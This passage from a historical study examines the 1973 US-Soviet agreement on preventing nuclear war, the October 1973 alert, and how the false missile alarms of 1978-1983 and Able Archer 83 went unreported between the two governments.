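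China mattered at least as much. Soviet diplomats had failed in 1970 to interest Washington in joint action against provocative attacks, and Brezhnev later raised the subject himself. According to Kissinger, Brezhnev told him on a hunting trip at Zavidovo that the United States and the Soviet Union had a joint obligation to keep China from becoming a big nuclear power. Kissinger replied that he recognized no such responsibility. On the last day of the visit, Dobrynin made sure Kissinger had understood that Brezhnev was serious.

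Kissinger gave this account to the Chinese, the people he most wanted to frighten about Soviet intentions. But Brimelow, who had no such motive, had also concluded the previous summer that one important effect of both Soviet drafts would have been to give Moscow a freer hand with China.

The evidence that Moscow meant to divide NATO is weaker. The idea of a localized nuclear war would certainly have strained the alliance, and Kissinger agreed with the British that the Soviet government was still trying to change the balance of power. But no Soviet document among these records states that aim, and a leader who only wanted to keep nuclear weapons off his own territory might have made the same proposal.

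After the signing, Moscow sought wider international support for the agreement. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Fred Iklé told Kissinger that Soviet diplomats had suggested that Britain "accede" to, or join, the agreement. They had also urged Washington to present the text jointly with them at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Iklé suspected that they would next approach other governments and seek a UN resolution praising the agreement. He thought both moves could be designed to isolate Beijing, since China would look like an enemy of peace if it refused to join in.

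In September 1972, Moscow told Washington that it would introduce a UN declaration against the use of force and for a permanent ban on using nuclear weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972). The United States abstained in the vote. Iklé saw a resolution on the new agreement as a natural sequel to that declaration.

He recommended telling Moscow firmly that the agreement was bilateral and that neither side should seek endorsements without the other's consent. On 10 November a National Security Council staff member marked the matter as needing no further action, so Washington may never have sent the warning. Iklé was also partly guessing, because only the approaches to Britain and over Geneva had happened. More signatories could have helped in a crisis, since Britain also had nuclear weapons. A resolution praising the agreement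 could not have, so Moscow's interest in one would be hard to explain except as political signaling.

### What Nixon and Kissinger wanted

Kissinger described his aims differently to different listeners. To the British in August 1972, he presented the talks as damage control. He said the Soviets always opened with an extreme demand, and a patient negotiator could remove their positions one by one until the proposal had little force. Nixon did not want to rebuff Brezhnev. According to the National Security Archive record, the administration also did not want Americans to class it with either the hawks or the doves, and believed it could act firmly abroad only if people saw that it was ready to work for détente.

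In May 1973 Kissinger presented the same agreement to the Chinese as a trap for Moscow. If the Soviet Union had a duty to consult before using force and attacked without consulting, he argued, the United States would have a legal basis for joining others against it. The United States had no such basis for defending countries that were not formal allies, including China. Kissinger also wanted to gain time, and to make any Soviet attack an abrupt shift from relaxed relations to war, so that nobody could blame it on a long build-up of tension.

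The annotated draft was a political signal, because he prepared it to persuade Beijing that the United States was not conspiring with Moscow. Its explanation of American aims is therefore less reliable than an internal memorandum. But the agreement's wording supports part of that explanation. American negotiators got Moscow to extend the pledges to other countries, which is what they would want if they were building a case against a future attack on China.

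The June summit was another reason to finish the agreement. Kissinger told the Chinese that only general principles on limiting strategic weapons, not a concrete agreement, would be ready for Brezhnev's visit. An agreement with "Prevention of Nuclear War" in its title would partly make up for that. Kleiman reports that European officials suspected Brezhnev of exploiting Nixon's need for a harmonious summit as the Watergate scandal grew. The scandal might explain why Nixon settled in the spring of 1973, but it doesn't explain why he began negotiating. Moscow made its first proposal before the Watergate burglary, and Kissinger was already drafting replies in August 1972, when the scandal had done Nixon little harm.

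Nixon recognized the agreement's limits. On the day he signed it, a White House tape recorded him telling his press secretary that "every war starts by breaking a treaty".

James Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance because both feared that such challenges could lead to conflict. On that view, an agreement meant partly to manage China and the allies could still have been a sincere attempt to prevent war. This interpretation fits Brezhnev's proposals better than Kissinger's answers. The two governments did not agree on which challenges to contain, and Kissinger used the negotiation to protect China's position. But the idea of dealing jointly with other nuclear powers survived. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Vladivostok summit of November 1974 records that President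 Ford and Brezhnev discussed a treaty on responding to a nuclear attack by a third party, an idea Nixon had raised earlier.

### Reactions in London, Paris, Bonn and Beijing

British officials knew the most and still had doubts. Brimelow thought any text Moscow might accept would probably weaken confidence in the American deterrent, and he thought it better not to follow up the Soviet proposals at all. But he did not believe the White House could be dissuaded, so he tried to make its next message to Brezhnev as harmless as possible. Britain also had something to gain from being helpful. On the same visit, American officials gave his colleague from the Ministry of Defence four options for modernizing the British nuclear force.

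Other allies learned of the agreement much later. A West German minister told Kleiman that, apart from the British prime minister, only Chancellor Willy Brandt and President Georges Pompidou had heard about it before the signing, and only in the last stages. Brandt kept his promise of secrecy so strictly that he did not tell his own foreign and defense ministers. He sent Washington comments on the text without advice from the people who would have to defend it.

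The West German government worried that the United States might have promised to consult Moscow before defending West Germany, even if Soviet tanks crossed the border. The foreign minister, Walter Scheel, flew to Washington on 11 July, reportedly to ask about this among other things, and the defense minister, Georg Leber, followed within a week. Leber said on his return that the agreement would lapse the moment anyone attacked a NATO member. According to Kleiman, officials were still protesting in September.

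French officials noted that Washington had refused for years to give de Gaulle the kind of consultation it now promised Brezhnev. Their complaint was partly about status, but it was also practical, because Kissinger had told reporters that such an agreement might have averted several Berlin crises. That implied the two superpowers would deal with each other directly over a European city.

Beijing was hostile too, despite having seen successive drafts. Kissinger told reporters that he had no particular reason to think the Chinese would approve. One of their objections may have improved the text, since Kissinger explained in his commentary that the narrower wording on quarrels among other countries "takes into account the observation" about that clause. Kleiman doubted that the agreement would protect China. A promise to Washington was unlikely to stop a Soviet government frightened enough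 to attack Chinese nuclear sites, and the Soviets might tell the Americans shortly beforehand and claim to have consulted them.

American officials responded to these complaints by playing the agreement down. Kissinger said there was "nothing self enforcing" about it, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's senior military officer, reportedly said it "does not mean a hell of a lot". The two governments therefore sent conflicting signals, with Moscow advertising a partnership that Washington assured its friends did not exist.

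### The October crisis

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Kissinger, by then secretary of state as well as national security adviser, flew to Moscow on 20 October and negotiated ceasefire terms, which the UN Security Council adopted two days later. Israeli forces kept advancing and trapped Egypt's Third Army. The National Security Archive says its documents show Kissinger giving the Israelis a "virtual green light" to violate the ceasefire.

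On 23 October Brezhnev protested over the hotline. A note on Brezhnev's *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) shows that the first copy arrived at 12:36 p.m. Nixon answered 34 minutes later. He said he understood that the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire, but promised to insist that Israel respect it.

The fighting continued. *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) arrived at 10 p.m. on 24 October and proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. Brezhnev wrote that if Washington refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

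Kissinger and other senior officials met at the White House that night. Nixon later wrote that he had asked for the meeting and had wanted "even the shock of a military alert". In *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, the historian Radchenko (2018) writes that Nixon was reportedly indisposed and that Kissinger, his secretary of state, took charge. Early on 25 October the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, ordered the alert to deter a Soviet intervention.

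The sequence of messages comes from the documents themselves and from the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*.

| Washington time | Message or action | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October, 10 p.m. | Brezhnev proposes a joint force and threatens to act alone | Dobrynin to Kissinger |
| 24 October, 11:55 p.m. | Nixon presses Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to withdraw his request for Soviet troops | Secret channel to Cairo |
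| 25 October, early morning | American forces go to DEFCON 3 | None |
| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | Nixon replies to Brezhnev | Delivery to the Soviet embassy |
| 25 October, later that day | Brezhnev says he has sent 70 observers and accepts working with American ones | Dobrynin to Kissinger |
| 26 October, from about 9 p.m. | Brezhnev sends a further message | Hotline |
| 27 October, 1 a.m. | Nixon answers and defends the American response | Hotline |

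The White House wrote to Cairo and raised the alert before it answered Brezhnev, which took it more than seven and a half hours. Soviet officials learned of the alert from the news. In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) wrote that radio stations were reporting the higher readiness of American nuclear forces before the White House called him.

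Nixon and Kissinger wanted Moscow to notice the alert. Kissinger says in his memoirs that they had to reject the proposal in a way that "shocked the Soviets". Explaining the alert would have made it less frightening, so Washington's silence served their purpose, though it would have been a dangerous lapse if the alert had been a precaution. Article IV assumes that both governments want to calm a crisis at once, but in October Washington thought it had to raise the danger before lowering it.

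### Who broke the agreement?

In his reply of 25 October, Nixon warned Brezhnev that sending troops unilaterally would violate Article II, the promise to refrain from the threat or use of force. Kissinger had made a similar argument in June, when he told reporters that moving large forces into sovereign countries would not be consistent with the spirit of the agreement. Moscow could have answered that Sadat had invited the troops and that their declared task would be to enforce a ceasefire the Security Council had ordered.

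Dobrynin advised Moscow to use the agreement against Washington by demanding an explanation of the alert under Article IV and making the demand public, perhaps in the Security Council. His reasons were largely about publicity. He believed the White House was using the alert to distract Americans from Watergate and to claim that its firmness had stopped the Soviet Union. He did not want anyone to think Moscow had yielded.

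Brezhnev ignored this advice. In his reply, he concentrated on observers and Israel's conduct, and did not mention the alert or the agreement. Dobrynin (1973) copied the reply into his journal, in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. Kissinger was plainly relieved, and said he had hoped for such an answer but had not been sure of it.

A neutral judge would have found it hard to decide between the two governments. Brezhnev consulted Nixon before acting but attached a threat, and Nixon replied only after putting nuclear forces on alert. Each could claim to have met Article IV and accuse the other of breaking Article II.

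The argument about wording continued over the hotline. In *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon justified the alert by quoting Brezhnev's letter, but he misquoted it. Brezhnev had written of what would follow if Washington could not act "jointly" with him. Nixon's version has "promptly" instead, which turns an offer with a threat attached into something closer to an ultimatum. The error seems to have done no harm, as the worst of the crisis had passed by then.

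### What the agreement contributed

The same events could have happened almost unchanged if Nixon and Brezhnev had never signed the agreement in June. The hotline already existed. Kissinger and Dobrynin had been meeting privately since 1969, and they conveyed the most dangerous exchange of the crisis. The ceasefire came from Kissinger's trip to Moscow, and a UN force without troops from the permanent members of the Security Council took the place of the proposed joint force. Its first units were flying in from Cyprus when Nixon wrote on 27 October.

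One argument in Nixon's reply was based on the agreement, as was one in a memorandum whose advice Brezhnev did not take. The warning about Article II may have influenced Brezhnev, but the alert, the prospect of fighting Americans and the UN alternative were all stronger reasons to stop. No document from these days shows either leader delaying or softening a step because of the agreement.

The June agreement may even have encouraged the misunderstanding. Soviet officials had spent the summer celebrating a shared responsibility for peace, and Brezhnev presented his proposed joint force as "a good example of our agreed actions". But the understanding he cited was apparently the one reached with Kissinger in Moscow that week. He also had better grounds for optimism than the June agreement, because Nixon had instructed Kissinger during those talks to work with Moscow on imposing a peace settlement.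 National Security Archive documents show that Kissinger was shocked and refused to comply.

Radchenko thinks that American officials misread Moscow, taking the letter for a calculated attempt to exploit a weakened president. "They find a cripple facing impeachment," Kissinger said to Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, that night. Radchenko sees bad crisis management in newly released documents, with Brezhnev exhausted and dependent on sleeping pills, and his colleagues perhaps quietly restraining him. He credits luck for much of the outcome. On the night of 24 October, Washington chose to shock Moscow rather than hold the consultation that the agreement required. If Radchenko is right, real consultation would have been valuable, because a frank question might have revealed how unsure Moscow was.

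Kissinger claimed in June that the agreement could have averted crises like the one over Cuba, but he concluded in his memoirs that it had "achieved little that was positive". His later judgment fits the events of October better, although he had done as much as anyone to ensure that the agreement required little and to bypass it when it applied.

Adam Scheinman, a former American nonproliferation official, took a more favorable view in "To prevent nuclear war, borrow from 1973", a 2018 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The model has some appeal because governments can sign such a pledge without counting warheads or admitting inspectors, and officials who favor talks can cite the duty to consult. But a new version would meet the same difficulty unless it named a channel, set a deadline for the first reply and specified whether a government may put its nuclear forces on alert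 before answering the other side's last message.

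## False alarms without notification, 1978-1983

The October 1973 crisis tested the two governments' promise to consult each other. Between 1978 and 1983, warning systems on both sides repeatedly showed attacks that were not happening, which tested the narrower promise to report false alarms. The 1971 accidents agreement was already in force, and the coded messages of the 1976 protocol had been available since March 1977, but no known record shows that Washington or Moscow used either one for any of these alarms.

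Our knowledge of the American alarms comes mainly from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an investigation by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), and from declassified White House and Pentagon papers. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) is the best guide to the Soviet alarms. Podvig relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and warns that documentary evidence is "virtually nonexistent".

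| Date and side | Cause | Missiles shown | Duration | Known military response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 1978, Soviet | Training data on a live radar computer | An attack from China, number unknown | Ended about seven minutes before the projected impact | None |
| March 1979, Soviet | A computer treated a calibration trajectory as real | One American missile | Unknown | None |
| 3 October 1979, US | A rocket body falling out of orbit | One, from a submarine | A few minutes | Conference call only |
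| 9 November 1979, US | Test data on a live display | Over 200 from submarines; 1,400 in all by one account | Under six minutes | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off |
| 28 May 1980, US | Apparently the same fault as in June | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| 3 June 1980, US | A faulty computer chip | 2, then 200, from submarines; later some land-based missiles | Minutes | Bomber crews started engines; a command plane took off in the Pacific |
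| 6 June 1980, US | The same chip | Land-based missiles, number unknown | Minutes | Bomber crews started engines |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet | Satellite software misread difficult lighting | One, then several | Minutes | None |

### Inside the American alarms

In March 1978, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that the warning system had produced seven false alarms since 1960 (Brzezinski, 1978). In all seven, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that ran the system, had no confidence that the attack was real. Three months later, Odom (1978) described another false alarm in *Daily Report Item*. It lasted from 4:42 to 4:49 p.m. and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in one of its radar systems.

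Officers handled such reports through three levels of conference call. When a sensor detected something unusual, duty officers at four command posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president would join only at the top level, a missile attack conference. In the eighteen months to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, almost two a week. Four incidents led to threat assessment conferences, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

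On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. According to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), the duty officer at the Pentagon considered escalating the call to include Brzezinski and Defense Secretary Harold Brown. He decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom added that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but only with "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

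On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass attack appeared on NORAD's live display. Brown credited the system's redundancy with exposing the error, in an explanation to Carter that Odom sent up for Brzezinski's signature (Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). Satellites and some radars sent data to the other command posts directly as well as through NORAD, and the direct feeds showed no attack. Officers noticed the mismatch within a minute.

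Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on "full alert". Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, and the State Department told NATO the same. The National Security Archive has reported that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This contradicts both Brown and the NORAD officers who told Senator Hart they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Brown's version is more detailed, but he had reason to reassure the president, and the White House was not satisfied with it. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called it "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball", according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*.

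In March 1980, Soviet forces set off an alarm by firing four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

The June alarms came from a communications device at NORAD. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's emergency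 plane taxied into position for takeoff. The Pacific Command's equivalent plane took off, after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The test reproduced the false attack warning, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time the president's plane did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

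### Brzezinski's phone call

The best-known story of these false alarms comes from Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff. By his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

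The National Security Archive dated this call to 9 November 1979 when it published the first documents in 2012. Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. His date is almost certainly wrong, because Hart and Goldwater list no threat assessment conference on that day.

That leaves 9 November and 3 June. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November. The hour fits June better, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and Odom wrote afterward that he had monitored the call "last night". The figure of 2,200 also points to June, since a chip that turned zeros into 2s might produce such a number. A 1979 press report, summarized in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), places the November alarm in the "morning" without giving an hour, and quotes officials who considered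 it too minor to notify top leaders. Gates or Brzezinski may have merged two alarms in memory, though this evidence cannot prove it.

The story is relevant to the agreements whichever date is correct. Brzezinski was one of the three officials who could pass on the president's approval for a hotline message. In Gates's account, Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets and to make sure SAC was launching its planes, but nobody suggested asking Moscow.

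### Did the duty to notify apply?

Article 3 of the 1971 accidents agreement, which covers unidentified objects and interference with warning systems, fits some of these alarms better than others.

In the October 1979 alarm, a radar detected a real object that officers could not identify. They took it seriously enough to consider waking the secretary of defense. On a strict reading of the agreement, Washington should have notified Moscow while the track was still on the screen.

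The alarms of November and June are harder to classify because no sensor had detected anything. Test data and a broken chip caused them, and nobody had interfered with the system. A lawyer could argue that the article did not cover them because there were no unidentified objects, although they were the kind of mistake the agreement was meant to make less dangerous. The best counterargument is that officers could not know in the first minute that the objects were imaginary.

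In March 1980, any duty to notify would have fallen on Moscow. Article 4, which covers planned launches toward the other side, may not have applied, because the American accounts do not establish where the missiles were meant to land. Of the false alarms in this period, this was the one that a routine launch notice was most likely to have prevented, and the 1988 launch agreement required notice of every such launch.

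The Soviet alarm of January 1978 exposed a different gap, because the supposed attacker was China, which had no comparable agreement with Moscow. According to Podvig, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing off his equipment to a senior party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff in Moscow. Any mistaken retaliation would have been against China, so the event hardly threatened a war between the two signatories. Too little is known about the March 1979 alarm to say whether Article 3 applied.

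The strongest Soviet case came in September 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, when a satellite system reported missile launches from American territory. The alarm apparently reached the General Staff automatically. The earliest account Podvig cites appeared in 1993.

The lack of known messages proves little by itself, because presidents kept most of their hotline exchanges secret and Soviet records are even poorer. There is better evidence that Washington did not notify Moscow of the November 1979 alarm. Brezhnev wrote to Carter that he had learned of it from "reports". American officials then argued for weeks about how to answer him. The obvious reply would have been that Washington had already notified Moscow, but they did not say this in any surviving draft or memorandum. In June 1980 Soviet diplomats again had to ask what had happened. For the other alarms, it is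 harder to rule out an unknown message.

### Brezhnev's complaint

Ambassador Dobrynin delivered Brezhnev's message to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance four days after the November alarm. Some American records give the date as 14 November, but Vance (1979) told Carter about the visit in a report written on the evening of the 13th.

Brezhnev accepted that the alarm might have been an accident. But it troubled him that such an accident could happen at all, and he called it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He insisted that the safeguards had to work "not 99, but all 100 per cent" of the time. He also complained that, according to reports, nobody had told Carter or the secretary of defense, and wrote that the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing it.

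He did not accuse Washington of breaking the 1971 accidents agreement, or even mention it. Perhaps his advisers thought it did not apply. They may also have been reluctant to bring up a duty that Moscow had its own reasons to avoid, since a Soviet computer had mistaken an American calibration trajectory for an attack eight months earlier.

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the message was sincere. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called it "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". The Soviet news agency TASS had just published similar comments, and NATO ministers were to decide on 12 December whether to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. Odom wanted a sharp reply before Moscow could bring protesters into the streets. Gates had drafted a milder one, which Pentagon officials were trying to toughen.

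Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, at first wanted no reply, because he saw no reason to "overload the circuits with another protest". Brzezinski wrote "he is right!!" in the margin beside this. On 16 November Shulman set out his objections to the Pentagon's draft in a memorandum, later released by the State Department (1979). He wrote that such alarms were not rare, that the complacency about them disturbed him, and that Americans would worry too if they learned that a similar Soviet alarm had sent a dozen planes into the air. He called the draft "kindergarten stuff" and suggested telling Brezhnev that his concern was understandable, that the press accounts were incomplete, and that Carter agreed there should be no such errors.

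According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the sharper version by accident. He reportedly disliked it but did not want to reopen the matter, so his aides could only arrange for a more junior official to deliver it.

NATO governments were the first to receive an account of the false alarm. *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, a cable of 28 November published by the Office of the Historian, described to American diplomats the test data, the checks that exposed it and the fighters that had taken off. The State Department wanted allies to hear this before Moscow could "cast unwarranted doubt" on American nuclear control. The cable wrongly attributed the fighter launch to an earlier alert that had never happened.

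On 4 December, three weeks after Brezhnev's message, an official from the State Department's European bureau gave a Soviet diplomat the American reply, which called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet embassy responded on 19 December that this was not satisfactory. It insisted that Moscow had not been trying to start an argument and had acted from a "profound and natural concern". Neither Brezhnev's message nor the Archive's summaries of these two notes mention the 1971 accidents agreement.

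Carter privately agreed with much of Brezhnev's complaint. He wrote on Defense Secretary Brown's explanation of the alarm, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." Washington had told Moscow that Brezhnev's message was inaccurate while Carter was making one of the same points to Brown.

Odom was probably right that Soviet officials hoped to influence the NATO decision, but their concern could still have been sincere. Brezhnev sent his message secretly, and even Odom found the false alarms frightening, having written of a "very chilling experience" after the October call. The two governments could have used the exchange to discuss what each should tell the other after an alarm, but they focused on tone instead.

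They did little better in 1980. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko raised the June alarms with the American ambassador in Moscow, and on 16 June, almost two weeks after the first of them, Dobrynin asked Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, about them. Muskie reassured him that human judgment would keep false signals from creating a danger of war.

### Whether a message could have arrived in time

In 1977, the U.S. Department of Defense estimated that it took about five minutes to send an approved message and ten to translate a reply. Asking Soviet officials a question and getting an answer would therefore have taken at least fifteen minutes, even if they had replied immediately. During the October alarm, Odom thought he had four or five minutes.

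The coded question, ATOM 222, would have sped up the message to Moscow but not the reply. Even if the question had taken no time, translating an ordinary reply would have taken twice as long as Odom had.

Land-based missiles would leave more time, because they take about 30 minutes to arrive. If American officers spend six minutes assessing the alarm, as they did in November, and a question and answer take fifteen, nine minutes are left. Gates put the president's time for deciding on retaliation at three to seven minutes, which leaves Soviet officials two to six minutes to find out what has happened and write a reply. If the code cuts sending from five minutes to one, they have six to ten minutes. A duty officer could check a launch schedule in that time, but he probably could not wake the general secretary and get his approval for an answer.

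These figures all exclude the time needed to get the president's approval. The conference calls held during these alarms stopped below the level that would have included him. Checking US sensors was much faster than asking Moscow, and satellite and radar data had usually resolved the alarm before anyone could have briefed the president.

A message meant to reassure does not face the same deadline. On 3 June, Washington could have told Moscow, without needing a reply, that American bomber crews were starting their engines because of a computer fault. The message only had to reach Soviet officers before they reacted to what they saw. A command plane was over the Pacific for several hours, which left plenty of time to send it.

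In June 1980, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether a false alarm might set off a chain reaction, with Soviet officers responding to the American alert. One official did not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviets had "the safeguards we do".

### What stopped the alarms

Soviet safeguards were stronger than the official knew, according to Podvig. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet planners considered launching missiles on warning of an attack but decided against it. Their radars, on Soviet territory, would have detected incoming missiles too late, and the planners expected to have enough weapons left to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who believed this had little reason to launch their missiles before an attack could destroy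 them.

The launch procedure followed from that choice. In peacetime the system physically could not carry out a launch order. If an alarm passed the General Staff's checks, the duty officer would set up a call that probably included the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. These leaders could then send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even then, the leaders could decide not to respond, and they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

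The preliminary command carried a risk because it allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union also began preparing to fire back while an attack was still under way, but it planned to wait for the first detonations, so a false alarm alone could not trigger a launch.

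Soviet officers also distrusted their equipment. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile force command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed it; the others recognized that something had gone wrong.

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov made a similar judgment. He was the duty officer at the satellite command center when its computer reported one missile launch and then several more. His crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but they could not see any missiles in the satellite's visual images. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that a surprise attack seemed unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the satellite system was new and unproven.

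Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and he finds no evidence that it considered acting on Petrov's, which could have triggered at most the preliminary command. Officers higher up would probably have recognized the error without Petrov, though his report helped.

Podvig describes how the system was designed to work, and most of his evidence comes from people who served in it. Leaders in a crisis might have departed from the procedure. Some of the safeguards were also unplanned and depended on circumstances. Officers who ignore a warning system because it is unreliable may start to trust it once engineers improve it, and the assumption that war would follow a long crisis offers no protection once a crisis has begun.

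American forces relied more on cross-checks between satellites and radars than on a plan to wait. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. Scott Sagan and Bruce Blair, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, were less confident. Sagan argued that the same errors could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Blair thought that new American plans for launching under attack had weakened the older practice of waiting for confirmation.

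None of these explanations involves notification. Podvig credits the retaliatory posture, the expectation that a crisis would precede an attack, and the operators' distrust of their machines with reducing the danger. Moscow never tried to explain its launch procedure to Washington. An explanation might have reassured Americans more than a report on any one alarm, but they would probably have doubted it, as they doubted the 1982 Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

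### Does an alarm resolved in minutes need a notice?

There is a reasonable defense of the silence. By the time anyone could have sent a message, officers knew there was no attack and so had no risk of war to report. The full text of ATOM 222 includes a statement that the event could create a risk of nuclear war. A premature notice sent in the middle of the night because of a faulty chip might therefore have alarmed Moscow more than silence did. If Washington had reported every possible threat its officers discussed, it would have sent almost two messages a week, and Soviet officials would soon have stopped paying attention.

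This defense works well for questions sent during an alarm but less well for a short explanation afterward. Washington already had a sensible threshold for sending an explanation, the threat assessment conference, which officers convened four times in eighteen months. One message after each conference would not have been too many. The 1976 protocol had no code for an alarm that was already over, but an ordinary hotline message or a call to the Soviet embassy would have been enough.

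Newspapers reported the November alarm within days despite Washington's silence, and Brezhnev formed his view of it from an incomplete version. By sending a prompt note, Washington would have admitted an embarrassing fault in the weeks before the NATO decision, but Moscow was already using that fault for propaganda, so confirming it would have done little further harm. Washington could also have used the note to explain why an American command plane had taken off without the president.

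American officials apparently did not weigh these arguments. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom warned Brzezinski in June 1980 of "public perception and political problems". He proposed an outside commission, a new directive on nuclear targeting, and better protection for the president's ability to command after an attack. The declassified parts of his memorandum contain nothing about telling Moscow. A month later, another White House adviser suggested a study of accidental nuclear war. Odom opposed it in *Meeting with Eizenstat on WH Study of Accidental Nuclear War* (1980), writing that the White House had so far kept the matter "in the Pentagon where it belongs" and that a study would only reduce public confidence.

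The missing notices probably did not affect how these alarms ended. They matter more as evidence that officials were not in the habit of reporting false alarms. Officials who did not report one that was over, harmless and already in the newspapers seem unlikely to have reported one during a crisis.

### Able Archer

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials may have feared that it was cover for a real attack.

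According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Soviet commanders handed the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, the nuclear briefcase and prepared a response, but called it off when they realized that the exercise was not an attack. The Center also says that Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and chose not to raise the alert level of Western forces. The president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill informed". The board also worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons during the leadership changes of those years, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

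Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, supports part of this account. In an interview published by the National Security Archive (2018), he recalled that his and other nuclear forces went on "combat alert", but he never came close to launching his weapons. In a September 1984 letter from the same collection, the head of the KGB said the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike". The letter shows a lasting fear of surprise attack, but it doesn't show that anyone mistook this exercise for one.

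Skeptics have found errors in the more dramatic accounts of the exercise. According to one claim, critiqued on the Archive's blog, Unredacted, American troops moved Pershing missiles into the woods of southern Germany. Any such missiles would have been the older Pershing 1A, which could not reach the Soviet Union. The first Pershing II units became operational only in December 1983, a month after the exercise.

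The evidence for a real Soviet precaution is stronger than the evidence for a near-launch. Podvig's account of the launch procedure helps explain how the alert could be real without a launch being near, because the General Staff could probably raise the readiness of its forces well before anyone sent a preliminary command. Even so, the alert made other errors more dangerous. Petrov had dismissed his alarm partly because an attack seemed implausible, but an officer on combat alert in November might have found the same signal easier to believe.

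None of the notification duties applied to Able Archer. NATO had suffered no accident, launched no missile and detected no unidentified object. The 1973 prevention agreement required consultation if a risk of nuclear war appeared, but Moscow would have had to reveal its fear and its alert to the side it suspected, and no record shows that it did. Even the 1989 agreement on strategic exercises would not have required notice, because it covers heavy bombers and Able Archer was a rehearsal for headquarters staff.

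## The fear of lulling and the first scholarly verdicts, 1982-1989

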